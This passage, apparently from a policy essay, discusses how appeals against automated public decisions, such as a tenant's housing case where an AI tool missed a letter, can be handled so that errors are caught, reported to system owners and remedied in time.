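A court is also limited to what the office kept and is willing or forced to hand over. The plaintiffs in the US humanities case were large organisations with lawyers, and even they needed a court-ordered search to learn about the use of ChatGPT. Ms A could win without such a search, but the city might then pay her and close the case without learning that the tool had dropped the letter.

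How officials handle a successful objection therefore matters to other tenants too. In the Dutch municipality, complaints about a decision go to the responsible caseworker, and de Troya and colleagues warn that there may be nobody looking for patterns across them. A better procedure would send each objection to someone who had no part in the decision. It would also send every correction to the system owner, with the tool's version and the document the tool had missed.

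For small decisions that are easy to reverse, a quick appeal can be enough if the letter is clear and the authority checks a sample of the cases nobody contests. A resident who is wrongly refused a parking permit can object online and park elsewhere for a week. When an authority wants to stop an existing benefit, it can limit the harm by continuing to pay until it has dealt with the objection. This would not help Ms A, who has no payment to continue. If her objection succeeds after six months, the city can pay her the arrears, but she may already have had to give up the flat.
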